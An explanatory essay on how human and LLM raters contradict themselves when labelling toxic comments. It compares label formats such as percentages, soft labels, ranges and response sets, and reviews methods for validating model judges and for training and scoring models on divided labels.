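The percentages make the two comments look like the same kind of case. The other formats distinguish them, but the response sets do so only because "Very Toxic" is an option. If the only options were "toxic" and "not toxic", Ana would tick both for each comment.

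Her doubts about the two comments have different sources. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous when there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague when the concept itself is poorly defined. The street comment is ambiguous, while the headline comment is vague because the definition of toxicity doesn't specify how rude a comment must be to count as toxic.

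### Percentages

Several questions can produce a number between 0 and 100, and Ana could reasonably give a different number each time.

| Question about the headline comment | Quantity | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How toxic is this comment, from 0 to 100?" | Degree of toxicity | 30 |
| "If you rated this again next month, how likely would you be to call it toxic?" | Her response probability | 40% |
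| "How many raters out of 100 would call this toxic?" | Share of raters | 25 |
| "Is this comment toxic, and how sure are you?" | Confidence in one answer | "Not toxic", 60% sure |

If researchers ask only "How likely is it that this comment is toxic?", some raters may give the degree and others the share. The average of their answers then has no clear meaning.

A confidence score also doesn't show what the rater is unsure about. Ana may be completely sure that the headline comment is slightly rude but quite unsure whether slight rudeness counts as toxic. If she reports 60%, we can't tell which of these judgments she means. Asking her to rate the comment's severity first, and then her confidence in that rating, would make this clearer.

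### Soft labels from one rater

A soft label usually comes from many raters who each pick one option. If 30 of 100 raters answer "toxic", the label is 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic". Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, collected a full soft label from each rater instead. They used 1,000 low-resolution photographs from ten categories, such as frog, truck and airplane. Earlier raters had disagreed on most of these images.

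The 248 raters, all in the United States, had to name the most probable category for each image and give its probability. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories the image definitely did not show. The researchers also told them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, which brings in the share of raters who would choose each category. Someone who is certain that an image shows a frog might still expect 20 people in 100 to get it wrong.

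The stated probabilities often add up to less than 100%. If a rater gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers have to assign the remaining 10%. They can spread it over all eight other categories, or only over those the rater didn't rule out.

Suppose Ana gives the headline comment 70% for "slightly toxic" and 20% for "not toxic", and rules out "very toxic" and "extremely toxic". The remaining 10% goes to "moderately toxic", the only label left. If the researchers ignored what she ruled out, they would split that 10% evenly among the other three labels and record a 3.3% chance that the comment is extremely toxic.

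To combine $M$ raters, Collins and colleagues average the probability $p_k^m$ that each rater $m$ gives to option $k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^m$$

They explain the advantage with an image that every rater thinks is 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another. If all the raters pick the likelier category, a dataset of single answers will show perfect agreement. The same could happen with the street comment. If every rater sees a 25% chance that it is a threat, all of them may answer "not toxic", and the share who call it toxic will be 0. An average of their soft labels would still be 25%.

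This argument assumes that raters' doubts are the same at each reading. If raters lean towards "toxic" one day and "not toxic" the next, their votes will split, which already reveals their doubt. Soft labels should therefore add the most information for comments that leave raters just as unsure at every reading.

The raters' doubts were informative. Their top choice matched the image's official category about 84% of the time, and one of their top two choices matched it 92% of the time. The second choice was therefore right about half the time when the top choice was wrong, compared with 11% for a random guess among the other nine categories. The spread of the soft labels, from about six raters per image, also correlated at 0.60 with the spread of single answers from about 51 raters.

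Soft labels take longer, however. Raters took a median of 32 seconds to give a soft label for an image and 1.8 seconds to pick one category. At those rates, six soft labels take 192 seconds and 51 single answers take about 92. The difference should be smaller for comments, because raters have to read the text in either format.

The percentages may also add little once a rater has named a second option. Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels that split the probability evenly between a rater's top two choices. The classifiers' average error on one test set was 1.300, compared with 1.281 with the full soft labels, and each figure had a margin of error of at least 0.06. The researchers conclude that the percentages help. The differences are in that direction but are too small to confirm it.

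### Ranges

Ana could report a range by answering "What are the lowest and highest scores, from 0 to 100, that you would consider reasonable for this comment?" If Alwin and Krosnick's theory of attitudes is right, she would then not have to pick one acceptable score partly at random.

Her range of 20 to 40 works well for the headline comment because its position shows that the comment is mild and its width shows how unsure she is. For the street comment, she has to mark 0 to 95 to include both readings. That range also includes 50, a score she doesn't think is right under either reading. A researcher who took the midpoint would record the comment as moderately toxic.

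The width of Ana's range also depends on what she thinks "reasonable" means. She might leave out only scores she finds absurd, while Ben leaves out any score he wouldn't give himself. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for something they can check, such as a range that will contain the score the rater gives the same comment two weeks later.

Raters would probably have to mark wide ranges to pass that check. In the slider experiment by Graham and colleagues, two scores from the same worker for the same translation differed by 14 points on average, even within one batch. If the differences follow a bell curve, a range centred on the first score would need to be about 45 points wide to contain the second score 80% of the time. A 20-point range would contain it only 43% of the time.

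Both ends of a range can also move between readings, so exact repeats would be rare. If Ana answers 20 to 40 in one round and 30 to 50 in the next, her ranges overlap on 10 of the 30 points they cover together. Researchers would have to report this overlap instead of a self-disagreement rate.

### Response sets

Luke Guerdan and colleagues argue for response sets in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a paper on AI models that act as raters, or "judges". Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its answers with those of people who each picked one option. Guerdan and colleagues argue that requiring a single pick, which they call forced choice, hides information whenever a person thinks more than one answer is reasonable.

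For toxicity, the forced-choice instruction is to select "the ONE option that best applies", while the response-set instruction is to select "ALL options that could reasonably apply". Under both instructions, raters choose from "Very Toxic", "Toxic" and "Not Toxic".

With two options, there are three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. Suppose that raters who accept both answers choose "toxic" 20% of the time when they have to pick one. These three imaginary crowds would then give identical forced-choice answers:

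| Crowd | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Picks "toxic" if forced | Includes "toxic" in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Most people in crowd A think that "toxic" would be a mistake, while nobody in crowd C does. A dataset of forced choices would contain the same share of "toxic" labels, 20%, for both crowds.

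Guerdan and colleagues describe how such answers arise with the equation

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who hold each stable response set, meaning the options they would consistently endorse if they answered carefully. The matrix $E$ contains the probabilities that a rater records a different set by mistake. The matrix $F$ contains the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced to choose one. The result, $O$, is the distribution of answers researchers see.

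Suppose that in crowd B, one in ten of the raters who accept both options overlooks "toxic" and acts as if only "not toxic" applied. With the response sets in the same order as in the table, the equation becomes

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.19 \\ 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

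The mistakes leave the recorded share who accept only "toxic" at 10%, raise the share who accept only "not toxic" from 40% to 45%, and lower the share who accept both from 50% to 45%. The 45% who still accept both pick "toxic" a fifth of the time, which adds 9 points to the 10% who accept only "toxic".

Researchers can't calculate the shares of the three response sets from the forced choices. Even if raters make no mistakes and $F$ is known, two of the shares are unknown (the third follows because they add up to 100%), and the forced choices provide only one number. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", so that each rater can have just one acceptable answer.

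One way to specify a task fully is to add a clearly defined "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. Another is to tell raters which answer to give in those cases, for example "toxic" whenever that would be reasonable. Under that rule, 60% of raters in crowd B would answer "toxic", the same share who include it in their sets of reasonable answers.

Under the model, forcing raters to choose one answer could also cause within-rater inconsistency. Suppose Ana always thinks both answers are reasonable for the headline comment, but chooses "toxic" 20% of the time when she has to pick one. She would contradict herself on 32% of repeats, although her opinion of the comment never changed. If she gave a response set instead, she would include both answers every time and never contradict herself.

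But that 20% could also mean that a fifth of the raters who accept both options always choose "toxic" and the rest never do, in which case nobody would contradict themselves under either format. The model doesn't distinguish these cases because it assumes that $F$ is the same for all raters of a comment. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of uniformity may not hold in practice, and it probably doesn't, because raters differ in how readily they call comments toxic.

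### How the format changed the choice of judge

Using response sets can reverse the ranking of two model judges. Suppose the human raters are crowd B, and two models each rate the same comment many times. Model X has the same response sets as the humans, but always picks "toxic" when a set contains both options. Model Y behaves like crowd A, and its response sets never contain more than one option.

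| Rater | Picks "toxic" if forced | Includes "toxic" in the set | Includes "not toxic" in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Model X | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Model Y | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Model Y is perfect and model X is 40 points off when they are judged by forced choices, but the results are reversed when they are judged by response sets. Suppose a website removes comments that more than half of people could reasonably call toxic. It would remove this comment if it relied on model X or the human raters, but leave it up if it relied on model Y.

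Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. One task was rating toxicity in Civil Comments, using comments on which the original raters had disagreed. Each model answered the forced-choice and response-set questions ten times per item. The researchers then measured how well each model would match people's decisions about which items to filter out, and how well it would estimate how common such items are.

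The LLM judges that ranked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse at these tasks than those selected using response sets. In an example published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice. The models also differed widely in how they chose between options they considered equally acceptable, so they can't all have chosen as humans do.

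These results depend on response sets that no human gave. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed the human sets with a parameter called $\beta$. This is the chance that a rater who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If a share $o$ of raters picked "toxic", the share who would accept it is

$$o + \beta(1-o)$$

With $o$ at 30% and $\beta$ at 0.1, 37% of raters would accept "toxic". With $\beta$ at 0.3, 51% would, and a site that removes comments above 50% would take the comment down. The researchers varied $\beta$ and found that forced choices became less reliable as it rose.

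The 31% is therefore the worst case among several assumptions about what people would have answered. The researchers also define good performance in terms of response sets, which puts forced choices at a disadvantage. Readers who agree that a moderator should care about which answers are reasonable will accept that definition, but those who want to know which answer people think is best may not. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of format can matter a great deal, but it can't show how people would use response sets for toxic comments.

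According to the page that accompanies the code, only about 100 paired answers, each a forced choice and a response set, are needed to reconstruct the rest reasonably well. The page also suggests that response sets may save effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to agonise over a single choice, but may take longer when there are many options. It recommends more research on this.

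### Is reported doubt any steadier than a label?

All four formats assume that raters can tell when they are unsure. Experiments by Hampton and colleagues give some reason to question this, since students repeated only 54% of their "maybe" answers about categories two weeks later. If Ana's doubts come and go, her percentages and response sets will change too.

This objection applies especially to response sets for yes-or-no questions. Ana can answer "toxic", "not toxic" or both, so the format is equivalent to a question with an "unsure" option. Under the threshold model, such an option makes complete reversals rarer but lowers exact agreement.

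Percentages would waver even if Ana understood her own mind perfectly. Suppose that all the noise is in her impression, $x$, and that she knows her threshold, $c$, and the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$. On each reading she takes her impression at face value and reports

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a comment exactly on her threshold, $(x-c)/\sigma$ follows a standard normal distribution, so $q$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two of her reports would differ by 33 percentage points on average. If she also allowed for noise in her next reading, her answers would be less extreme, but the middle 80% of them would still range from 18% to 82%.

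Such reports are still worth collecting, because they are more useful than labels. For this comment, her yes-or-no answers, coded as 0 and 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5, while her face-value percentages have a standard deviation of 0.29. One percentage is therefore as precise as the average of three independent yes-or-no answers. However, a single report is too unstable to treat as a precise measurement.

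Collins and colleagues included a small test of stability in their experiment with soft labels for images. Each rater saw a batch of 27 images, including two repeats, for about 500 repeats in all. The researchers found no significant variability within raters. That is encouraging, but the repeats came in the same sitting, so raters may have remembered their earlier answers, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the answers were the same. The researchers say it is important to consider whether people's internal probabilities stay stable over time.

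Images may also be an easy case for reporting uncertainty. A blurry photograph has a right answer that the rater lacks the information to give. Students' doubts were much steadier about facts than about categories, and toxicity judgments are more like judgments about categories.

There is some evidence that people's doubt and inconsistency tend to occur together. Koriat and Sorka found that people were less confident when they gave their less usual answer. The French rater's "maybe" comments were under a tenth of the total but accounted for about ten of the eleven changes of side. Neither result shows that the same person would feel the same doubt about the same comment later.

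Researchers could test this for toxicity by asking raters to label a comment and estimate the chance that they would call it toxic in two weeks, then having them label it again at that time. If raters' estimates of 70% are accurate, they should call about 70% of those comments toxic in the second round. If they also answer independently each time, they should contradict their first label on 42% of those comments. Asking for the percentage in both rounds would show separately how much the estimates change.

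Researchers would need to check how each rater uses the numbers because, as Collins and colleagues point out, one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's. Ben might say 50% whenever he isn't certain, while Ana reserves it for comments that seem equally likely to be toxic or not. Response sets have a similar weakness. A rater who ticked every option for every comment would be perfectly consistent but give no information about the comments, so any consistency figure for response sets should come with their average size.

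Guerdan and colleagues argue that even hasty, error-prone response sets are good enough for ranking judges. Raters' mistakes change the target for every judge, so they may leave the ranking intact. However, the supporting experiments used simulated judges whose differences from the raters were unrelated to the raters' mistakes. If raters often overlooked mild toxicity and one judge did too, that judge would get undeserved credit.

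### Asking a model many times

When the rater is a language model, researchers can get a graded judgment without asking for one. They can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as Guerdan and colleagues did, or they can read the probabilities it calculates for each possible answer before responding.

Counting answers is imprecise with few runs. If a model has a 40% chance of answering "toxic", the share in ten runs will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. If the model's provider makes the answer probabilities available, researchers can read the exact figure after one run. But when a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may largely settle the answer. The final probability of "toxic" could then be 99% in one run and 1% in the next, so researchers would still have to repeat the question.

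Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a model's most probable score for a text with using the average of all possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. The average worked better.

Suppose a model rates two comments on the five-point toxicity scale. It gives the first comment probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% for scores of 0, 1 and 2, and gives the second 10%, 60% and 30%. The most probable score is 1 for both, but the averages are 0.8 and 1.2. Researchers still can't see the two readings of the street comment from an average, but they can if they keep the whole distribution.

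A model's probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random its choices are. If the model's internal score for option $i$ is $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of choosing that option is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A model that answers "toxic" 40% of the time for a given comment at a temperature of 1 will contradict itself on 48% of repeats. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability of answering "toxic" falls to 31% and its self-disagreement rate to 43%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model settles on "not toxic" and nearly stops contradicting itself. A researcher can therefore make a model look as consistent as they like by lowering the temperature, without improving its judgment.

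### How consistent are model raters?

*Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how consistently models rated the same items when they repeated several rating tasks three times. On SummaC, a set of tests for whether summaries are faithful to their sources, the newer and larger models were more consistent. The most consistent, Alibaba's Qwen 3, had a Krippendorff's alpha close to 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Using five runs instead of three made no significant difference.

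The results varied a great deal with the question. When models rated summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were highly consistent about coherence and consistency with the source, but every model was inconsistent about fluency. The inconsistency on fluency may be partly an effect of the statistic, because alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly all items get the same rating, and most machine-written summaries are fluent.

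All the models were less consistent on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots. Qwen 3 was again the most consistent, with an alpha of 0.563, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. When three judgments aren't all the same, at least two of the three possible pairs differ, so Qwen 3's self-disagreement rate was between 26% and 39%. That is no better than the rate of about 25% for crowdworkers who judged offensive language twice, two weeks apart. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but mood and fading memory can't explain the model's inconsistency.

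Averaging several runs makes a model's scores more reliable. For *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.748 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.87), and the reliability of the five-run average was 0.937. The formula for averaging noisy judgments gives the same value for $r = 0.748$ and $k = 5$, so the errors behaved as if they were independent from run to run.

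Averaging can't remove an error that a model makes every time. A judge that gave every comment a 50 would be perfectly consistent but useless. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately from agreement with human ratings. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response from 0 to 100 three times, and the study measured consistency by how often all three scores were identical.

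None of these studies measured self-consistency on toxic comments, and all of the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Newer models may be more consistent, but their answers will probably still depend on how researchers ask the question. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* studies such effects by comparing 120 combinations of model, rating scale and level of detail in the instructions. Repeating one version of the question wouldn't reveal these effects.

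### Whose uncertainty does a model's distribution represent?

Suppose a model answers "toxic" in 40% of runs, and 40% of people also call the comment toxic. The two figures may describe different things. The model's 40% is a response probability, which measures how much one rater's answers vary between runs. The human 40% is a share of raters, and some of it reflects lasting differences of opinion.

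In the Jigsaw data's repeated labels, individual raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic. Two different raters should disagree on those comments about 49% of the time. A model that answered "toxic" in 57.5% of independent runs would match the share of raters almost perfectly, but it would contradict itself 49% of the time, much more often than individual raters did.

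If researchers lowered the temperature until the model contradicted itself only 29% of the time, it would answer "toxic" in about 82% of runs, which would no longer match the share of raters who chose that label. One model that answers independently each time can't reproduce both the contradiction rate and the share of raters for these comments, whatever its settings.

A group of models could come closer to a varied group of people, because its members can differ consistently from one another. The nine models in *Rating the Raters* differed in severity, but for comments about Muslims they all shifted from their usual severity in the same direction, so they may share tendencies that a varied group of people would not.

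## How should labels be used when raters are inconsistent?

Some raters will contradict themselves in any label format, so anyone who trains or tests a model on their labels has to decide how to handle the contradictions. One option is to treat them as noise and try to recover the answer each rater would usually give. The other is to estimate how likely each rater is to give each answer, so that a 40% chance of answering "toxic" is kept as 40% instead of becoming "not toxic".

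### Recovering each rater's usual answer

Gordon and colleagues developed the disagreement deconvolution, a method for removing the noise. It tries to recover each rater's primary label, the one they would give most often if they saw the comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. The flip probability, $f$, is the chance that any one label differs from the primary label.

Two independent labels from the same rater differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so the self-disagreement rate, $r$, is

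$$r = 2f(1-f)$$

Solving for $f$, and taking the answer below one half, gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Among Jigsaw comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, $r$ was 0.291, so $f$ is about 0.176.

The next step is to correct the share of raters who called a comment toxic. If "toxic" is the primary label of a share $p^*$ of raters, the observed share, $p$, consists of the members of this group who didn't flip and the members of the other group who did:

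$$p = (1-f)\,p^* + f(1-p^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

For a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 0.65, so a 60/40 split becomes roughly 65/35. Gordon and colleagues replace negative shares with 0.

The paper's illustration of this example instead shows 54% toxic, 28% not toxic, and 18% "non-primary labels". The first two figures are the 65/35 split multiplied by $1-f$, and the remaining 18% are the flips. The difference has little effect on the results, because the method draws ten labels at random from the three groups and discards the non-primary ones. This usually leaves about eight labels instead of ten, still split about 65/35.

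Many datasets contain no repeated labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues use a technique from recommender systems to predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters, and they count wrong predictions as flips.

### What happened to the Jigsaw scores

Gordon and colleagues used the corrected labels to retest toxicity classifiers, mainly with ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. When each comment has several test labels, each label counts as a separate example, so a comment with a 65/35 split supplies both toxic and non-toxic examples.

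A neural network with a design popular in Jigsaw's public competition had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against the corrected labels. These results are from 2021, and this type of model predates today's language models, so they are not a guide to current systems.

For comparison, Gordon and colleagues imagined a classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly.

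| Labels used to test the perfect majority predictor | Average flip probability | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All individual labels, uncorrected | 0 | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Corrected, with flips estimated from repeats | 0.122 | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Corrected, with flips estimated from similar raters | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.623 |

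Precision is the share of labels that are "toxic" among all labels on the comments the predictor classifies as toxic. Recall is the share of all "toxic" labels that are on those comments. Based on an estimate of how often raters change their label when they rate the same comment again, about half of the "toxic" labels were on comments that most raters considered acceptable.

The table shows that the correction itself raises the scores. They fall because the test compares the classifier with individual raters instead of with the majority. The size of the correction also depends heavily on how the researchers estimate flips, since the two methods give ROC AUCs of 0.734 and 0.806 for the same predictor.

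The majority predictor has the highest possible accuracy but not necessarily the highest possible ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. ROC AUC also depends on how a classifier ranks comments that have the same majority label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of three kinds of comment, and "toxic" is the primary label of 0%, 40% and 80% of raters. The majority predictor gives the first two kinds the same score and gets a ROC AUC of 0.78. A classifier that predicts the percentages gets 0.87. The neural network's ROC AUC of 0.726 was therefore close to that of a perfect majority predictor, but not necessarily close to the best possible score.

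To validate the method, Gordon and colleagues used the cases in which a Jigsaw rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. They built an ideal test set from each rater's most common answer, which they treated as the primary label. They then built an ordinary test set from one random label per rater and corrected it using flip probabilities estimated from other data. The correction closed only 27.4% of the gap in the majority predictor's accuracy between the ordinary and ideal test sets, and 35.5% of the gap in its ROC AUC.

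They also compared flip probabilities. The estimate from repeats was 0.112, and 0.101 of the labels in these cases differed from the rater's most common answer. These two figures would be close even if the formula gave the wrong flip probability, because when a rater gives three labels, the expected share that differs from the most common one is always half the self-disagreement rate. A share of 0.101 therefore implies a self-disagreement rate of about 0.202, which the formula converts to a flip probability of 0.114. The comparison confirms only that the self-disagreement rate was similar in both sets of data.

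### What the correction does to slight toxicity

Suppose every rater has a 0.3 probability of calling the headline comment toxic. Everyone's primary label is then "not toxic", and the flip probability is 0.3. The corrected share is (0.3 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0, so the comment gets the same label as a thank-you note, although raters called it toxic in 30% of viewings.

The method finds each rater's most common answer, as it was designed to. But if raters contradict themselves because a comment is close to their threshold, their less common answers are evidence that the comment is slightly toxic, and the method discards that evidence.

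Separately, the formula underestimates the average flip probability whenever researchers pool raters whose flip probabilities differ, because the curve that gives $f$ as a function of $r$ bends upwards. Suppose half the raters never flip and the other half flip 50% of the time. The average flip probability is 0.25. The average self-disagreement rate is also 0.25, because the first half never contradict themselves and the second half do so on 50% of repeats. From that rate, the formula gives a flip probability of only 0.15.

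The correction can move the share in the wrong direction. Take the imaginary crowd in which half the raters have a response probability of 0.7 and half have 0.1. "Toxic" is the primary label of half the raters, so the true share is 0.5. The observed share is 0.4 and the self-disagreement rate is 0.30, so the formula gives a flip probability of 0.18 and a corrected share of 0.34, which is further from the true share. The correction assumes that both groups flip equally often, but here the raters who lean towards "toxic" flip more often. Slightly toxic comments may often produce this pattern, because people who object to mild rudeness may be less sure of their answer than people who don't mind it.

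Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their deconvolution may not reduce noise if self-disagreement rates vary. They also concede that a rater might have accepted the other answer. In their example, a fact checker who gives an article two different labels has probably not made a mistake, but might give either label depending on which parts of the article they focus on. The deconvolution gives a classifier no credit for predicting the less common label, even if the fact checker would have accepted it. They suggest that future versions could weight each error by how much the rater minds it.

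The same formula works well for correcting misclicks while leaving raters' hesitation in the data. Suppose raters hit the wrong button 3% of the time, a rate researchers can estimate by including obvious comments among the repeats. A harmless comment would then have an expected "toxic" share of 0.03, and a comment whose share should be 0.30 would have about 0.31. Using 0.03 as the flip probability restores these to 0 and 0.30.

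### Training on the split instead of the winner

A model can learn from the split itself. In soft-label training, the target for each comment is the distribution of its labels, and the model is penalised according to the cross-entropy between this distribution, $p$, and its prediction, $q$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

If 40% of a comment's labels are "toxic", a model trained on that share has the smallest penalty when it predicts 0.4. A model trained on the majority label has a target of 0 for the same comment, so training pushes its prediction towards 0.

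Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training for classifying images, rating the politeness of texts, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the raters' answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its smallest possible value. Soft labels reduced it by 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs. The paper reports an average of 32%, but its detailed results average about 20%. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for sentence pairs and hardly changed for the other two.

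Soft-label training doesn't require a finished distribution for each item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on one label at a time, drawn at random from the raters' answers and redrawn on each pass through the data. If $y$ is the label drawn, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_y] = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

which is the same as for the soft label. The two methods therefore have the same goal on average, and they performed about equally well when the researchers used all the answers, about 50 per image. With only 5 to 50 sampled answers per image, drawing labels one at a time did slightly better in every comparison, though each rested on only five training runs.

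If Ana has a 0.3 probability of labeling a comment "toxic", each of her labels is a random draw from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. Her occasional "toxic" is therefore no more an error than her usual "not toxic", and a model that sees enough such labels will learn the 0.3 without anyone correcting them.

A soft label records only the average response probability, so a model trained on it can't learn whether the raters wavered or held firm but opposing opinions.

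### How many raters does a soft label need?

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset of sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 raters. Models trained on soft labels from all 100 raters did better than models trained on majority labels, and Kohli measured how much of that improvement remained when the labels came from random subsets of the raters.

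| Raters per item | Improvement in matching the distribution | Improvement in identifying which items divide raters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the distribution of answers mostly requires a good estimate of how common the top answer is, and a few raters are enough for that. Finding the items that divide people takes more raters, because it depends on the less common answers. Kohli found a similar pattern in DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Three raters gave 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution and 62% of the improvement in finding divisive items.

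Researchers sometimes avoid the expense by adding the same small amount of doubt to every majority label, a technique called label smoothing. In Kohli's main experiment, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing and 0.64 with real soft labels. Smoothing makes a model less confident about every comment, so the model can't learn from it that the headline comment is more doubtful than a thank-you note.

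### Scoring a prediction of 40%

Accuracy is a poor test of a model that predicts percentages, because predictions of 1% and 49% both count as "not toxic". A common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If a rater's response probability is $p$ and a model predicts $q$, its expected score for one label is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Lower scores are better. For $p = 0.4$, a prediction of 0 scores 0.40 on average, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a prediction of 0.4 scores 0.24, the lowest possible average. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if the true probability always gets the best expected score. Cross-entropy is proper too. With a proper rule, researchers can score a model against single labels from wavering raters without first identifying which labels are flips.

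The Learning with Disagreements shared task, a series of competitions for models that predict disagreement, has moved away from scoring with cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes the third edition, cites research showing that cross-entropy can behave counterintuitively as a distance between distributions. For labels without an order, the third edition mainly used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. For rating scales, it used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are. If everyone answers "slightly toxic" on a five-point toxicity scale, predicting "moderately toxic" would give a distance of 1, and predicting "extremely toxic" would give a distance of 3.

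The Wasserstein distance suits graded toxicity well, but absolute differences have a drawback when there are few raters. Suppose five raters each have a 0.3 probability of labelling a comment toxic. The prediction with the smallest expected Manhattan distance from their answers is 0.2 rather than 0.3, because the median fraction of toxic labels from five such raters is 0.2. With one rater, the best prediction would be 0. A model can therefore improve its score by understating slight toxicity. The competition's irony dataset had about five raters per item, and one of the two systems that tied for first place on its soft labels had been trained directly to minimise Manhattan distance.

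Models in the competition also had to predict individual raters' answers. The overall winner, a language model called Opt-ICL, used examples of a rater's earlier labels to predict new ones. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while information about raters' age, gender and other characteristics made almost no difference. The top three systems produced their soft labels by combining predictions for individual raters.

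On irony, Opt-ICL still got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable. If raters contradicted themselves on 25% of repeats, even a model that correctly predicted every primary label would get at least 15% of the answers wrong. The competition has no repeated labels, so its data can't be used to check this. It also included no toxicity dataset in 2025. Every rater in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new rater's answers.

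### One true label for each group

One compromise is to keep the disagreements between groups of raters and remove the rest. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) assume that each comment has one correct label for each group, such as an age group. In their statistical model, a rater either gives the group's label or "spams", answering at random according to personal habits. The model estimates the groups' labels and each rater's rate of spamming together.

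Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the two groups disagreed on more items, conventional methods missed more of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. However, NUTMEG needed many raters when a group was small. With five labels per item, it identified the correct label for a group that made up 30% of raters 92% of the time. For a group that made up 10%, it did so only 89% of the time, even with 15 labels per item.

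On real data, training with NUTMEG's labels led to significantly better predictions of politeness ratings when the researchers grouped raters by age, education or gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, the subject closest to toxicity, NUTMEG did not differ significantly from the other methods. Ivey and colleagues suggest that raters' disagreements about offensiveness had little to do with their groups. Some comments were ambiguous, such as one that ended "What a gem!" and could have been sincere or sarcastic. Other judgments depended on personal taste, such as whether a compliment that contains a swear word is offensive.

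NUTMEG is a poor fit for within-rater inconsistency on borderline comments. If everyone in a group has a 0.3 probability of labeling each comment in a set toxic, the model will tend to infer that the correct label is "not toxic" and that the raters were spamming at least 30% of the time. It would lose the information that the comments are slightly toxic, as the deconvolution does, and would also classify careful raters as unreliable because they had worked on difficult comments. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated raters were just as likely to spam on easy items as on hard ones.

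Before running NUTMEG on the offensiveness data, Ivey and colleagues also reduced the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, to binary labels. They counted only ratings of 3 and above as offensive, so the labels no longer distinguished the mildest grade of offensiveness from none.

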